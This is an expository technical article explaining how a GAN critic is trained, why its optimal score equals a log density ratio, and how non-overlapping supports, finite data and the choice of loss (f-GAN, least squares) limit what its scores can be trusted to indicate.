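# What a GAN critic learns, and what its scores can be trusted to indicate

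## How a generator and a critic are trained together

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks with opposed training goals. The generator turns random numbers into new samples of data, usually images. The critic takes a sample and returns a single number, its score, which should be high for real samples and low for generated ones. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and called the critic a discriminator, as many papers still do.

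A finished GAN produces a new image by passing fresh random numbers through the generator, without using the critic. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) therefore describes the critic as a training device that identifies weaknesses in the current generator. Researchers are still working on the method more than a decade after it was introduced. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) removed many of the customary tricks, and their GAN still outperformed StyleGAN2, an established image GAN, on four datasets.

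People also use the critic for purposes other than training the generator. They use its loss to monitor training, discard generated samples with low scores, run it on images of unknown origin to detect fakes, treat its score as a measure of quality, or use the score as a reward when training another system. Each of these uses requires the critic's score to carry information that it was not directly trained to provide. In what sense does a critic learn to separate the real distribution from the generated one, and how far can we trust its score for each of these purposes?

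### One round of training

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A formula called the loss measures how bad the outputs are. The gradient of the loss gives how much the loss would change if each weight were changed slightly on its own. A training step moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

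Inkawhich (2018), in *DCGAN Tutorial*, gives a standard working example for the PyTorch software library. The training data are photographs of celebrities, cut down to 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 12,288 numbers. One round goes like this:

1. The program takes a batch of 128 photographs from the training set and gives them the label 1, for real.
2. It draws 128 lists of 100 random numbers each and runs them through the generator. The images that come out get the label 0.
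3. The critic scores both batches. Its loss is high where scores and labels disagree, and a training step changes the critic's weights to lower that loss. The generator's weights stay fixed.
4. The generated images go through the critic again, this time with the label 1. A training step changes the generator's weights so that such images will score higher. Now the critic's weights stay fixed.

The generator's update is unusual because the generator has no target image to compare its output with. The calculation starts at the critic's output and runs backwards through the critic's layers to the image, where it gives how much the score would rise if each of the 12,288 colour values rose slightly. It then continues back through the generator and does the same for every generator weight. Google's *The Generator*, a page from an online course, explains that the critic has to stay fixed during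 this update because the generator would otherwise be aiming at a moving target.

The generator never receives a training photograph, and everything it learns about faces comes through the critic's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this might be a statistical advantage, because pieces of the training images are not copied directly into the generator's weights.

The critic can be trained more or less thoroughly before each generator update. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several critic steps per generator step but used one, which takes the least computation. They argued against training the critic to completion every time because it would take too much computation and because, on a finite dataset, the critic would overfit to the peculiarities of its particular examples. Two years later Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, still preferred one step for each network. Others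 have given the critic extra steps or a larger step size. Under any of these schedules the critic is a partly trained classifier, and the generator has usually just changed, so a score from the middle of a run reflects the state of both networks at that moment.

### Score, logit and sigmoid

The score, written $s(x)$ for an input $x$, can be any number, positive or negative. To read it as a probability one applies the sigmoid function,

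$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

which squeezes the whole number line into the range between 0 and 1. Statisticians call $s$ the logit, or log-odds. Take an image with a score of 2. The odds that it is real are $e^2$ to 1, about 7.4 to 1, and the sigmoid gives a probability of 0.88. A score of 0 corresponds to 0.5, and a score of −2 to 0.12.

Goodfellow explains that the critic's output is the probability that an input is real, assuming half of all inputs are real. Even if the score of 2 were exactly right under that assumption, the same image would have about a 7% chance of being real in a stream where only one image in a hundred was real.

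Papers differ on where they put the sigmoid. Inkawhich's critic ends with one, so it outputs probabilities. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) applies the sigmoid inside the loss and plots the raw logits. Both forms carry the same information, but differences near 0 and 1 are easier to see in logits. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 look alike, while the matching logits are 4.6 and 9.2.

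### The two losses

Write $p$ for the real distribution, the source from which the training photographs came, and $q$ for the distribution of the generator's samples. The logistic critic loss is

$$L_{\text{critic}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\log \sigma(s(x))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\log\big(1-\sigma(s(x))\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. In practice the program averages over the two batches, and the real batch comes from the training set, since nobody has access to $p$ itself. A real photograph with a score of 2 adds −log 0.88, or 0.13, to its average. A generated image with the same score adds 2.13. Confident mistakes are expensive. A critic that returned 0 for every input would have a loss of about 1.39.

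For the generator, the simplest choice is to reverse the critic's aim and minimise the average of $\log(1-\sigma(s(G(z))))$, where $z$ is the random input and $G(z)$ the image. This works badly at the start of training. Early images are so poor that the critic rejects them with great confidence, and in that region the formula is nearly flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed another loss, which later writers call non-saturating:

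$$L_{\text{gen}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \sigma(s(G(z)))\big].$$

This is the critic's own loss for an image with the label 1, which is why the labels change in step 4 above. The slope of the first formula with respect to the score has size $\sigma(s)$, and the slope of the second has size $1-\sigma(s)$. For an image that scores −5, these are 0.0067 and 0.993, so the non-saturating loss passes back a signal about 150 times stronger. Goodfellow acknowledges that the reason for the change was practical, not theoretical. Chen (2026) notes in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* that the original version keeps the cleaner link to theory. The critic's loss is the same either way. Other GANs replace the logistic formula, so their scores don't have to be logits.

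### What the labels specify, and what they leave out

In the lecture notes *Generative Adversarial Networks*, Fleuret writes the critic's training data as a list of pairs, with each real sample labelled 1 and each generated sample labelled 0. The critic's only explicit task is to predict these labels, and Google's *The Discriminator* calls it "simply a classifier". Its loss has no term for sharpness, plausibility, beauty or how probable an image is. A generated face is labelled 0 even if it is flawless, and *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) treats good generated samples as mislabelled examples.

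Suppose the camera that took every photograph in a collection leaves a faint mark in the corner, and the generator does not yet reproduce it. The critic can bring its loss close to zero by checking only for this mark. It would then score a badly blurred photograph from the collection higher than an excellent generated portrait, and the loss would not reveal the problem.

The mark would not help the critic for long, because the critic's gradient would push the generator to reproduce it. Fleuret describes training as a process that keeps removing whatever statistical structure the critic has found to be specific to generated samples. Once the easy cues are gone, the critic can lower its loss only by using subtler ones, which may well include the things people mean by realism. The critic would still learn about these only as a by-product of learning to predict the labels.

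A distribution's density at $x$ is the amount of probability it places around $x$, per unit of volume. Nobody can write down this function for photographs of faces, and the generator has no formula for its own density either. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) calls a procedure that only produces data an implicit model, and one that states the probability of each outcome a prescribed model. The density ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ compares the density of real images, $p$, with that of generated images, $q$, at a single point. A ratio of 3 means that images like $x$ are three times as common among real samples as among generated ones.

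According to Goodfellow, training the critic yields an estimate of this ratio at every point, because for a fixed generator, the critic with the lowest possible loss gives the logarithm of the ratio as its score. He adds that the estimate can suffer from overfitting and underfitting, as in other supervised learning. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the critic does not need to be defined outside the supports of $p$ and $q$, the regions where these distributions have non-zero probability. An actual network still returns scores for images outside those regions, which neither source could have produced, but no training example has constrained those scores.

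### Three meanings of "separates real from generated"

Telling real samples from generated ones can refer to three different abilities. *Training-set separation* is telling the training examples from the current generator's samples, and it is the only one of the three that the critic's loss measures during training. *Distribution-level separation* is telling unseen samples of the real distribution from the current generator's samples. To test for it, researchers need held-out data, which are real samples that they set aside before training and never use for an update. *General fake detection* is telling real from generated samples whatever generator or dataset they came from.

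A critic could be perfect at training-set separation and have neither of the other abilities. For example, a critic large enough to store a training set of 2,000 portraits could work as a lookup table, scoring any image in the set +5 and any other image −5. Its loss would be about 0.013, compared with 1.39 for a critic that always returns 0. But it would give a new portrait by the same photographer −5, the same score it gives a generated image, so it would lack distribution-level separation.

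The critic also hasn't learned to detect fakes in general. Real photographs from elsewhere score −5, while a generated copy of one of the 2,000 portraits would score +5. This failure is easier to miss because images from any other generator also score −5, which looks like success if no one tests the critic on other real photographs.

One way to compare two GANs is to run each one's critic on the other's generated images. *Generative Adversarial Forests for Better Conditioned Adversarial Learning* (2018) notes that an overfitted critic does very well in this comparison, because the other generator's images are not in the set it has memorised. The paper therefore held back a tenth of the real images and counted the critic's errors on those as well.

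A critic that could separate the distribution of real images from its generator's would not necessarily detect fakes in general. It might tell new real portraits from its generator's images by a texture that only this generator leaves, and so be useless for detecting another generator's images.

### FID, a measure that does not depend on the critic

To judge a generator without relying on its critic, researchers mostly use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. They passed 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, and recorded the values in one of its late layers, the features. They did the same with the real training images. For each set they then computed the mean $m$ of the features and their covariance matrix $C$, which describes how the features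 vary together. The distance is

$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_p - m_q\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(C_p + C_q - 2(C_p C_q)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature had mean 3 and standard deviation 1 over the real images, and mean 5 and standard deviation 2 over the generated ones, the FID would be 4 + 1 = 5. Lower is better. FID describes a whole set of images and gives no verdict on any single one, whereas a critic scores images one at a time.

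Heusel and colleagues checked the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) by damaging face photographs with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and by mixing in unrelated pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage.

FID has become less informative at low values. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for real validation images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, measured against the training images. Many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower, nominally better than real photographs, yet their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

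Because FID uses only means and covariances, a set of images can also match on both without resembling real images. *What FID Hides* (2026) reports an experiment that started from random noise and adjusted 512 small images until their feature statistics matched those of ImageNet. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7. Real held-out images scored worse in the same test, at 58.6, partly because 512 images are far too few to estimate the covariances well. FID is therefore most useful for following one generator through a training run, or for comparing generators with clearly different scores under identical conditions. It is least reliable when images have been optimised against it.

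## The argument that the critic learns a density ratio

Goodfellow's statement that a trained critic estimates the density ratio rests on a short calculation about the optimal critic. This is the function that would minimise the critic's loss for a fixed generator, given unlimited data and a network able to represent any function. No actual critic is optimal, so how much its scores can be trusted depends partly on how close it comes to this function.

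### Deriving the optimal critic

As a single integral over all possible inputs, the logistic loss reads

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \int \Big[-p(x)\log\sigma(s(x)) - q(x)\log\big(1-\sigma(s(x))\big)\Big]\,dx.$$

Suppose one could set the score at each input without affecting the score at any other. The integral is then smallest when the bracket is smallest at every single $x$. At one such $x$, $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are just two numbers, and the only unknown is the score $s$. The slope of the bracket with respect to $s$ works out as

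$$(p+q)\,\sigma(s) - p.$$

This is negative for very low scores and positive for very high ones. It crosses zero once, at the minimum, where

$$D^*(x) = \sigma(s^*(x)) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Here $D$ is the usual symbol for the critic's output after the sigmoid, and the star marks the optimum. The odds $D^*/(1-D^*)$ are equal to $p/q$, and the score is the logarithm of the odds, so

$$s^*(x) = \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

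Goodfellow and colleagues proved the formula for $D^*$ in the same pointwise way. The optimal score is positive where real samples are more common than generated ones, negative where they are less common, and zero where the two are equally common. If the generator matched the real distribution exactly, the optimal critic would return 0 for every input.

Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan reach the same result through Bayes' rule, without minimising anything. Imagine a large pool of samples in which a share $\pi$ is real and the rest is generated. Someone draws one sample $x$ from the pool and asks for the probability that it is real. Bayes' rule gives

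$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{P(\text{real}\mid x)}{P(\text{generated}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

When the shares are equal, the last factor is 1, and the density ratio is the odds that the sample is real. Any classifier whose probabilities are correct yields the density ratio, even if it isn't a neural network and was never used to train a generator.

### Where the argument comes from

Statisticians used classifiers for this purpose long before GANs. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan cite a 1998 analysis of case-control studies (which compare patients with healthy people) and later work in high-energy physics. The closest precursor to the GAN critic is noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen proposed in 2010. *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2012) restates their objective as that of a logistic regression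 that distinguishes observed data from artificial noise.

In noise-contrastive estimation, the researcher chooses the noise distribution and knows its density. The classifier's score is the log of a model's density minus the log of the noise density, so training the classifier also fits the model to the data. Multiplying the learned ratio by the noise density gives the data density $p$. This step can't be done in a GAN, because the generator's density $q$ is unknown. We could therefore get the ratio $p/q$ at a photograph from a perfect critic and still not know how probable the photograph is.

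Goodfellow points out that noise-contrastive estimation and GANs share a formula, but the first keeps the density model inside the classifier while the second keeps the generator. In noise-contrastive estimation, the noise stays the same throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as a weakness, because learning slows dramatically once the model is roughly right about even a few of the variables. A generator that keeps improving keeps the comparison difficult. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) uses the connection in the opposite direction, starting from a generative model that assigns a likelihood to each image and treating that model as a GAN critic.

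### An example with three kinds of image

Suppose every image is ordinary, blurry or rare, and all images of one kind are interchangeable. We can then use the probabilities of the three kinds in place of densities. Some real photographs are blurry, but the generator makes too many blurry images and almost no rare ones.

| Kind | Real, $p$ | Generated, $q$ | Ratio $p/q$ | Optimal score | $D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
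| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.125 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Blurry | 0.09 | 0.1999 | 0.45 | −0.80 | 0.31 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

Rare images make up only 1% of real photographs, but they score highest because this generator misses them. Ordinary images are ninety times as common in reality, but the generator makes them in nearly the right proportion, so their score is close to zero. Blurry images score low because the generator produces more than twice as many as it should.

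Suppose a second generator produces 98% ordinary images, 1% blurry and 1% rare. The values of $D^*$ become 0.48, 0.90 and 0.50, respectively. Blurry images now score highest and rare ones score about the same as ordinary ones, although the real distribution has not changed. An image's score is relative to the generator that the critic trained against.

The example also shows that an optimal critic can be bad at telling real images from generated ones. On an even mix of real images and images from the first generator, classifying an image as real whenever $D^*$ is above 0.5 is correct about 55% of the time. No other critic could do better, because the two distributions overlap so heavily. A critic with much higher accuracy on these images would have to be using something other than the two distributions, such as a memory of the training set.

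### What the derivation assumes

The result assumes a suitable loss, a fixed generator, a critic that can represent any function, unlimited data, overlapping supports, and equal numbers of real and generated samples. Ordinary GAN training satisfies some of these assumptions and only approximates others.

The logistic loss works because it is lowest when the critic's confidence is exactly right. A loss that only counted mistakes would be just as low for any score with the correct sign. In the example, scores of +1, −1 and +1 would give the same loss as 0.12, −0.80 and 4.61, and the sizes of the ratios would be lost.

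A fixed generator matters because the density ratio depends on $q$, the generator's density. If the generator changes while the critic trains, the critic's score reflects a blend of recent generators and lags behind the current one.

If the critic could be any function, it could give every input its own score, but a network's scores all come from the same weights. Suppose the critic's layers respond identically to blurry and rare images, so that both must receive the same score. The best score then depends on their combined probability, which is 0.10 among real images and 0.20 among generated ones. This gives a ratio of one half and a score of −0.69. Rare images drop from the top of the ranking to the bottom, even though the critic is optimal among the functions available to it. The error comes from layers that discard information. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with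 High Discrepancy* (2023) notes that a reversible transformation of the data leaves the ratio unchanged, because the factor by which it stretches space cancels between $p$ and $q$.

With limited data, the critic is trained on frequencies in a sample, not on the probabilities themselves. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* therefore distinguishes the optimal critic from the best "empirical" critic for a finite dataset. Ten thousand images from the first generator contain one rare image on average, and with probability 0.37 they contain none. If there are none, the critic can keep reducing the loss slightly by raising the score of rare images without limit. If there are two, and a hundred among the real images, the estimated ratio is 50 instead of 100. A GAN can generate new images indefinitely, but it has only a finite set of real ones, which a large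 enough critic may memorise.

Unequal numbers shift every score by the same amount. If the program pools all samples into one average, the optimal score becomes

$$s^*(x) = \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is again the share of real samples. With nine real images for every generated one, the shift is log 9, or 2.20. Blurry images go from −0.80 to 1.40, and the sigmoid then gives 0.80 where it gave 0.31 before. The ranking of the images does not change, and subtracting 2.20 restores the original scores. The loss of the previous section avoids the shift altogether, because it averages the real and generated batches separately and so gives them equal weight whatever their sizes.

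Subtracting the shift works less well for a classifier that has not finished training. Awaya, Xu and Ma (2025), in *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios*, simulated pairs of distributions with known ratios and fitted ensembles of small decision trees. In one two-dimensional scenario, the corrected classifier's mean squared error for the log ratio was 0.043 with 5,000 samples from each distribution, and 0.107 with 9,000 from one and 1,000 from the other. The error of a method that estimates the ratio directly rose from 0.025 to 0.049, so some of the increase comes from having only 1,000 samples on one side. Awaya and colleagues attribute much of the rest to early stopping. An unfinished classifier stays close to its starting output of one half, and after the correction, one half means a ratio of 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. A GAN critic is also an unfinished classifier,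 so pooled and unequal batches might bias it in the same way, although these experiments used trees, not networks.

### When the supports do not overlap

Goodfellow's derivation assumes that both densities are non-zero everywhere. Where only real samples can occur, $q(x)$ is zero, so $D^*$ is 1 and the log ratio is infinite. Where only generated samples can occur, $D^*$ is 0 and the log ratio is minus infinity. A network always returns a finite score, so it can never reach the optimum in these regions. More training pushes the scores further from zero, so their size depends on the training schedule as well as on the data.

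Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, argued that this is the normal case for images. Goodfellow notes that a generator can cover the whole space of images only if it has at least as many random inputs as outputs, and the generator in Inkawhich's tutorial turns 100 random numbers into 12,288 colour values. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, for the usual kinds of network layer, the possible outputs lie on a collection of surfaces with no more dimensions than the random input. For a generator like Inkawhich's, these surfaces have no volume in the full space. There is no equivalent proof for real images, but Arjovsky and Bottou cite strong evidence that these images also concentrate on a low-dimensional surface.

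Arjovsky and Bottou proved that there is a critic that gives 1 to real samples and 0 to generated ones with probability 1, if the two distributions are spread continuously over surfaces that have lower dimension than the space around them and do not align perfectly. Two sheets of paper in a room are a simple example. If the sheets cross, they cross along a line, which has no area, so a point chosen at random on either sheet is almost certain to lie off the other. The sheets could share a whole patch only if they were perfectly aligned there, and the slightest random nudge would destroy that alignment.

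Such a critic is optimal, but its output doesn't indicate how close the generated distribution is to the real one. Suppose real samples lie along a vertical line in the plane, and generated samples lie along a parallel line 0.01 to the right. A critic that checks only the horizontal position separates them perfectly, and would do so equally well if the gap were 1 or 0.0001. The usual measures of difference between distributions have the same defect. The optimal critic's loss is $2\log 2$ minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to $\log 2$ for distributions that don't overlap. At any nonzero gap, the divergence is at its maximum and the loss is zero. Arjovsky and Bottou observe that the generated samples "might look impressively good" even then.

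#### Why a perfect critic is a bad teacher

The generator learns from the slope of the critic's output around each generated image. A perfect critic can be completely flat there, with the output at 0 on the image and everywhere close to it, so that no small change to the image makes a difference. Arjovsky and Bottou turned this into a bound. If a trained critic's output and its gradient are together within $\epsilon$ of a perfect critic's, the gradient that reaches the generator under the original loss, $\log(1-D)$, is smaller than

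$$M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $M$ measures how strongly the generator's images respond to its weights. An $\epsilon$ of 0.01 allows a gradient of about $0.01M$, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.0001 only about $0.0001M$. The closer the critic gets to the optimum, the less the generator can learn from it.

The gradient of the non-saturating loss does not vanish in the same way, because it divides the critic's slope by the critic's tiny output, but this division makes it sensitive to the critic's errors. Arjovsky and Bottou modelled the remaining error of a nearly perfect critic as random noise and found that the generator's updates then have infinite variance. They concede that it is too strong to assume the errors in the output and its slope are unrelated, but they support the result with an experiment.

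Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN, an early image GAN, for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data. They then froze the generator and trained a new critic from scratch, which satisfies the fixed-generator premise and lets the critic approach its optimum. The critic's error fell quickly towards zero in all three cases, even after 25 passes, when the generated images were remarkably good. Its accuracy sometimes reached 1 in fewer than 50 updates. Under the original generator loss, the generator's gradient shrank as the critic trained, in the best case by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 updates. Under the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew quickly and became noisier, except where the GAN had already converged, and updating the generator with these gradients clearly lowered sample quality.

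The experiment is good evidence for the practical conclusion that training the critic close to its optimum harms the generator. GANs therefore rely on critics that are some distance from the density ratio. The experiment is weaker evidence that the supports do not overlap. The accuracies are running averages over training, and they do not rule out that the critic had begun to recognise individual photographs. A critic can also reach near-perfect accuracy on distributions that overlap everywhere, if they differ enough.

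### The density chasm

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, studied that second possibility. They found that when two distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still misestimate their ratio badly, which they called the density-chasm problem. They measured the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(p/q)$ over real samples, in units called nats. This is also the average score an optimal critic gives real images. In the three-kinds example it is 0.08 nats. They saw estimates fail above roughly 20 nats, where the average log ratio corresponds to a ratio of $e^{20}$, about 485 million. They add that distributions in high dimensions can easily be hundreds of nats apart.

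A critic can classify samples accurately and still estimate the density ratio badly, because the logistic loss is nearly flat once a sample is confidently classified. Suppose the correct score for a real sample is 20 and the critic gives it 10. The estimated ratio is too small by a factor of about 22,000, but correcting the score would only reduce the loss on this sample from 0.000045 to 0.000000002. The loss on real samples doesn't penalize scores that are too high either. Only generated samples in the same region could correct those scores, and where the true ratio is 485 million, there are hardly any.

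Rhodes and colleagues isolated the effect with two one-dimensional normal distributions centred at zero, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other of one millionth. Both densities are positive everywhere, so the supports overlap completely. The classifier had the correct form, and the researchers found its single unknown parameter by grid search, which rules out a wrong choice of function or imperfect training as the cause of any error. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the best-fitting parameter was still far from the true one, because the broad distribution rarely produces samples where the narrow one is concentrated. The chance that even one of its 10,000 samples falls within three millionths of zero is about 2%.

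More data helps very slowly here. Over the range Rhodes and colleagues tested, each multiplication of the number of samples reduced the error by only a roughly constant amount. By the standard formula for bell curves, this pair is only about 13 nats apart, so the figure of 20 is a rough guide, and estimates below it are not necessarily safe.

A GAN critic can therefore give a very high score that correctly identifies a sample as real but misstates the density ratio. If one photograph scores 12 and another 18, both are almost certainly real rather than outputs of this generator. But the scores don't establish that the second is $e^6$, or about 400, times as under-represented as the first, because the training data barely constrain the difference. Scores near zero, where real and generated samples mix, are much better constrained.

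### Ways to restore the overlap

#### Adding noise

Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding noise to both the real and generated inputs to the critic. The noise spreads each distribution off its thin surface into the surrounding space, so both have a density everywhere and the ratio is finite. The optimal critic then gives the ratio of the two noisy densities.

The size of that ratio depends on the noise. In the example of the two parallel lines 0.01 apart, the optimal score at a point on the generated line, away from the ends, is −0.005 when the noise has standard deviation 0.1, so the critic barely separates the lines. With noise of 0.01 the score is −0.5, and with 0.001 it is −50, although the gap between the lines is the same. Arjovsky and Bottou acknowledge that a divergence between noisy distributions depends on the amount of noise and is not an intrinsic measure of the original pair. Such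 scores are comparable only at a fixed noise level.

The generator's images also need noise during the generator's own update. If only the critic's training data are noisy, the critic's errors exactly on the generator's thin surface don't affect the critic's loss, because the surface has no volume. But the generator produces images only on that surface, so it could use those errors to lower its own loss with meaningless images. With noise in both updates, training brings the two noisy distributions together, and gradually reducing the noise should then bring the original ones together too.

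#### Intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues instead divided the gap into small steps. They paired real samples with samples from the other distribution at random and blended each pair in varying proportions, which produced a chain of intermediate datasets. They then trained a classifier for each pair of neighbours in the chain. Neighbours are hard to tell apart, so each ratio is moderate and its estimate reliable. Multiplying the ratios gives the ratio between the two ends, because every intermediate density appears once above and once below the fraction line:

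$$\frac{p}{q} = \frac{p}{m_1}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_2}\cdots\frac{m_K}{q}.$$

A log ratio of 20, for example, can become ten log ratios of about 2, each corresponding to odds of roughly 7 to 1.

On the two bell curves, the chain did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. In a test with correlated bell curves in up to 320 dimensions, the single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats, while the chain remained accurate up to 80. Rhodes and colleagues also built density models of handwritten digits by classifying the digits against noise with a known density. They scored these models in bits per pixel, where lower is better. Simple Gaussian noise scored 2.01, a single classifier improved this to 1.99, and the chain improved it to 1.35. When the noise came from a neural network that already imitated the digits well, the noise alone scored 1.12, and the two methods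 scored 1.10 and 1.09. A single classifier is therefore adequate if the two distributions are already close, as they may be in a GAN with a good generator.

Each classifier in the chain trains only on samples from its own step, but the method multiplies the ratio estimates from all of them for the same input. Some of those estimates may be unreliable when the input is unlike anything the classifier was trained on. Rhodes and colleagues found no problem with this in their experiments but wanted a deeper analysis. They did not try the method in GAN training.

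Later researchers have crossed the gap in other ways. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* replaces the separate two-way classifiers with one classifier for several distributions at once. Others let the steps become infinitely small and add up the change in log density along a continuous path. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *Any-Step Density Ratio Estimation via Interval-Annealed Secant Alignment* that this often requires hundreds of network evaluations for a single sample. They trained a network to predict the average change over any stretch of the path, so that one evaluation over the whole path gives the log ratio. Its accuracy was competitive with that of the earlier methods. All of these techniques require extra training on intermediate samples, which a critic saved from an ordinary GAN run has not had.

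#### A bounded ratio

One can also keep the two distributions as they are and estimate a quantity that cannot become infinite. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, compare the real density with an even mixture of real and generated samples:

$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\tfrac12\big(p(x)+q(x)\big)}.$$

The mixture has a positive density wherever $p$ does, so the denominator is never zero at a real sample. The relative density ratio is twice $D^*$, so it lies between 0 and 2, and it equals 1 for inputs that are equally common in both distributions. In the three-kinds example, it is 1.06 for ordinary images, 0.62 for blurry ones and 1.98 for rare ones.

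The relative ratio $r$ is only a rescaling of $D^*$, so it adds no information to the output of an optimal critic, but it can be easier to estimate than the plain ratio. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 samples from each of two bell curves, moving the curves apart in steps. At a shift of 8, where the curves hardly overlap, the distance estimated from the plain ratio was far below the true value, while the distance estimated from the relative ratio was almost exactly right. However, the relative ratio loses resolution at the extremes. Plain ratios of a thousand and a million become 1.998 and 1.999998, which no trained network could be expected to tell apart. Some estimation error also remains where data are scarce, and the results depend on the function that keeps the network's output between 0 and 2.

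Xu and colleagues used the relative ratio to examine finished generators, training a new network for each one with a loss other than the logistic. They scored 10,000 real test images of handwritten digits and 10,000 images from a DCGAN. Images of the digits 1 and 6 tended to score above 1, which means that the GAN produced too few of them, as with the rare images in the example. Because the real images came from a test set, memorisation cannot explain the pattern.

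Their result is harder to interpret for a diffusion model, a type of generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps. The model's celebrity portraits look realistic, yet 159,719 of 160,000 had a lower relative ratio than every real photograph. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model concentrates on frontal, evenly lit faces with simple backgrounds. But the network had trained on the real photographs used in this comparison, which may account for part of the gap.

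## How the training loss changes what a score means

With the logistic loss, the optimal score is the log density ratio. Many GANs use a different loss, so a score of 2 from their critics may correspond to a different ratio or to no ratio.

Most critic losses add a cost $a(s)$ for a real sample with score $s$ and a cost $b(s)$ for a generated one. At a single input the expected loss is $p\,a(s)+q\,b(s)$. Where this curve is smooth, its lowest point satisfies

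$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = -\frac{b'(s)}{a'(s)}.$$

*Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* (Zhang, Hou et al., 2026) states this condition for GAN losses in general. The right-hand side depends only on the loss, so it converts an optimal score into a density ratio. For the logistic loss, it is $e^s$. The conversion fails if many scores give the same right-hand side, or if the slope of the loss jumps at any point.

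*Designing GANs* (Basioti and Moustakides, 2020) starts from almost any strictly monotone function of the ratio and constructs a loss whose optimal critic is that function. A designer can therefore choose whether the critic estimates the ratio, its logarithm or a probability.

### f-GAN

Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, derived a family of GAN losses from f-divergences. An f-divergence applies a convex function $f$, with $f(1)=0$, to the density ratio and averages the result over generated samples. The critic's output $T$ maximises

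$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[T(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f^*(T(x))],$$

where $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. The only property of $f^*$ that matters here is that its slope is the inverse function of $f'$. At a single input the maximum lies where $p = q\,f^{*\prime}(T)$, which gives

$$T^*(x) = f'\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right).$$

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence this is $1+\log(p/q)$, for the Pearson divergence $2(p/q-1)$, and for the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence $-q/p$. In the example with three kinds of image, rare images have a ratio of 100, so these three critics would give them 5.61, 198 and −0.01. The dividing line between real and generated also moves. Nowozin and colleagues place it at $f'(1)$, the output for equal densities, which is 1, 0 and −1 respectively. The Kullback–Leibler critic gives blurry images 0.20, which is positive but below 1, and so on the generated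 side.

If $f'$ is strictly increasing, one can invert it to recover the ratio. Poole, Alemi and colleagues (2016), in *Improved generator objectives for GANs*, used this to train the critic on one divergence and the generator on another. They had to use the current critic in place of the optimal one, which they note biases the estimate of the divergence. They also found it more stable to have the network estimate a function of the ratio than the ratio itself, which can be extremely large or small. For total variation, where $f(u)=\tfrac12|u-1|$, the inversion fails because $f'$ is −½ for every ratio below 1 and +½ for every ratio above it.

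Anyone reading scores from a saved f-GAN critic also needs to know which number the program stores. Some divergences allow only certain values of $T$, so Nowozin and colleagues pass the network's raw output $V$ through a final function that keeps $T$ in range. For the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, this function is $-e^{-V}$, so the optimal $V$ is the log ratio even though the optimal $T$ is $-q/p$. For the squared Hellinger divergence, the optimal $V$ is half the log ratio. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) rewrites the family so that the optimal critic is the log density ratio for every $f$. The derivation requires $q$ to be positive everywhere, a condition that GANs often violate, according to the paper.

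### Least squares

Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, gave the critic a target number for each class, $b$ for real samples and $a$ for generated ones, and penalised the squared distance from the target. Setting the slope $p(s-b)+q(s-a)$ to zero gives

$$s^*(x) = \frac{b\,p(x)+a\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

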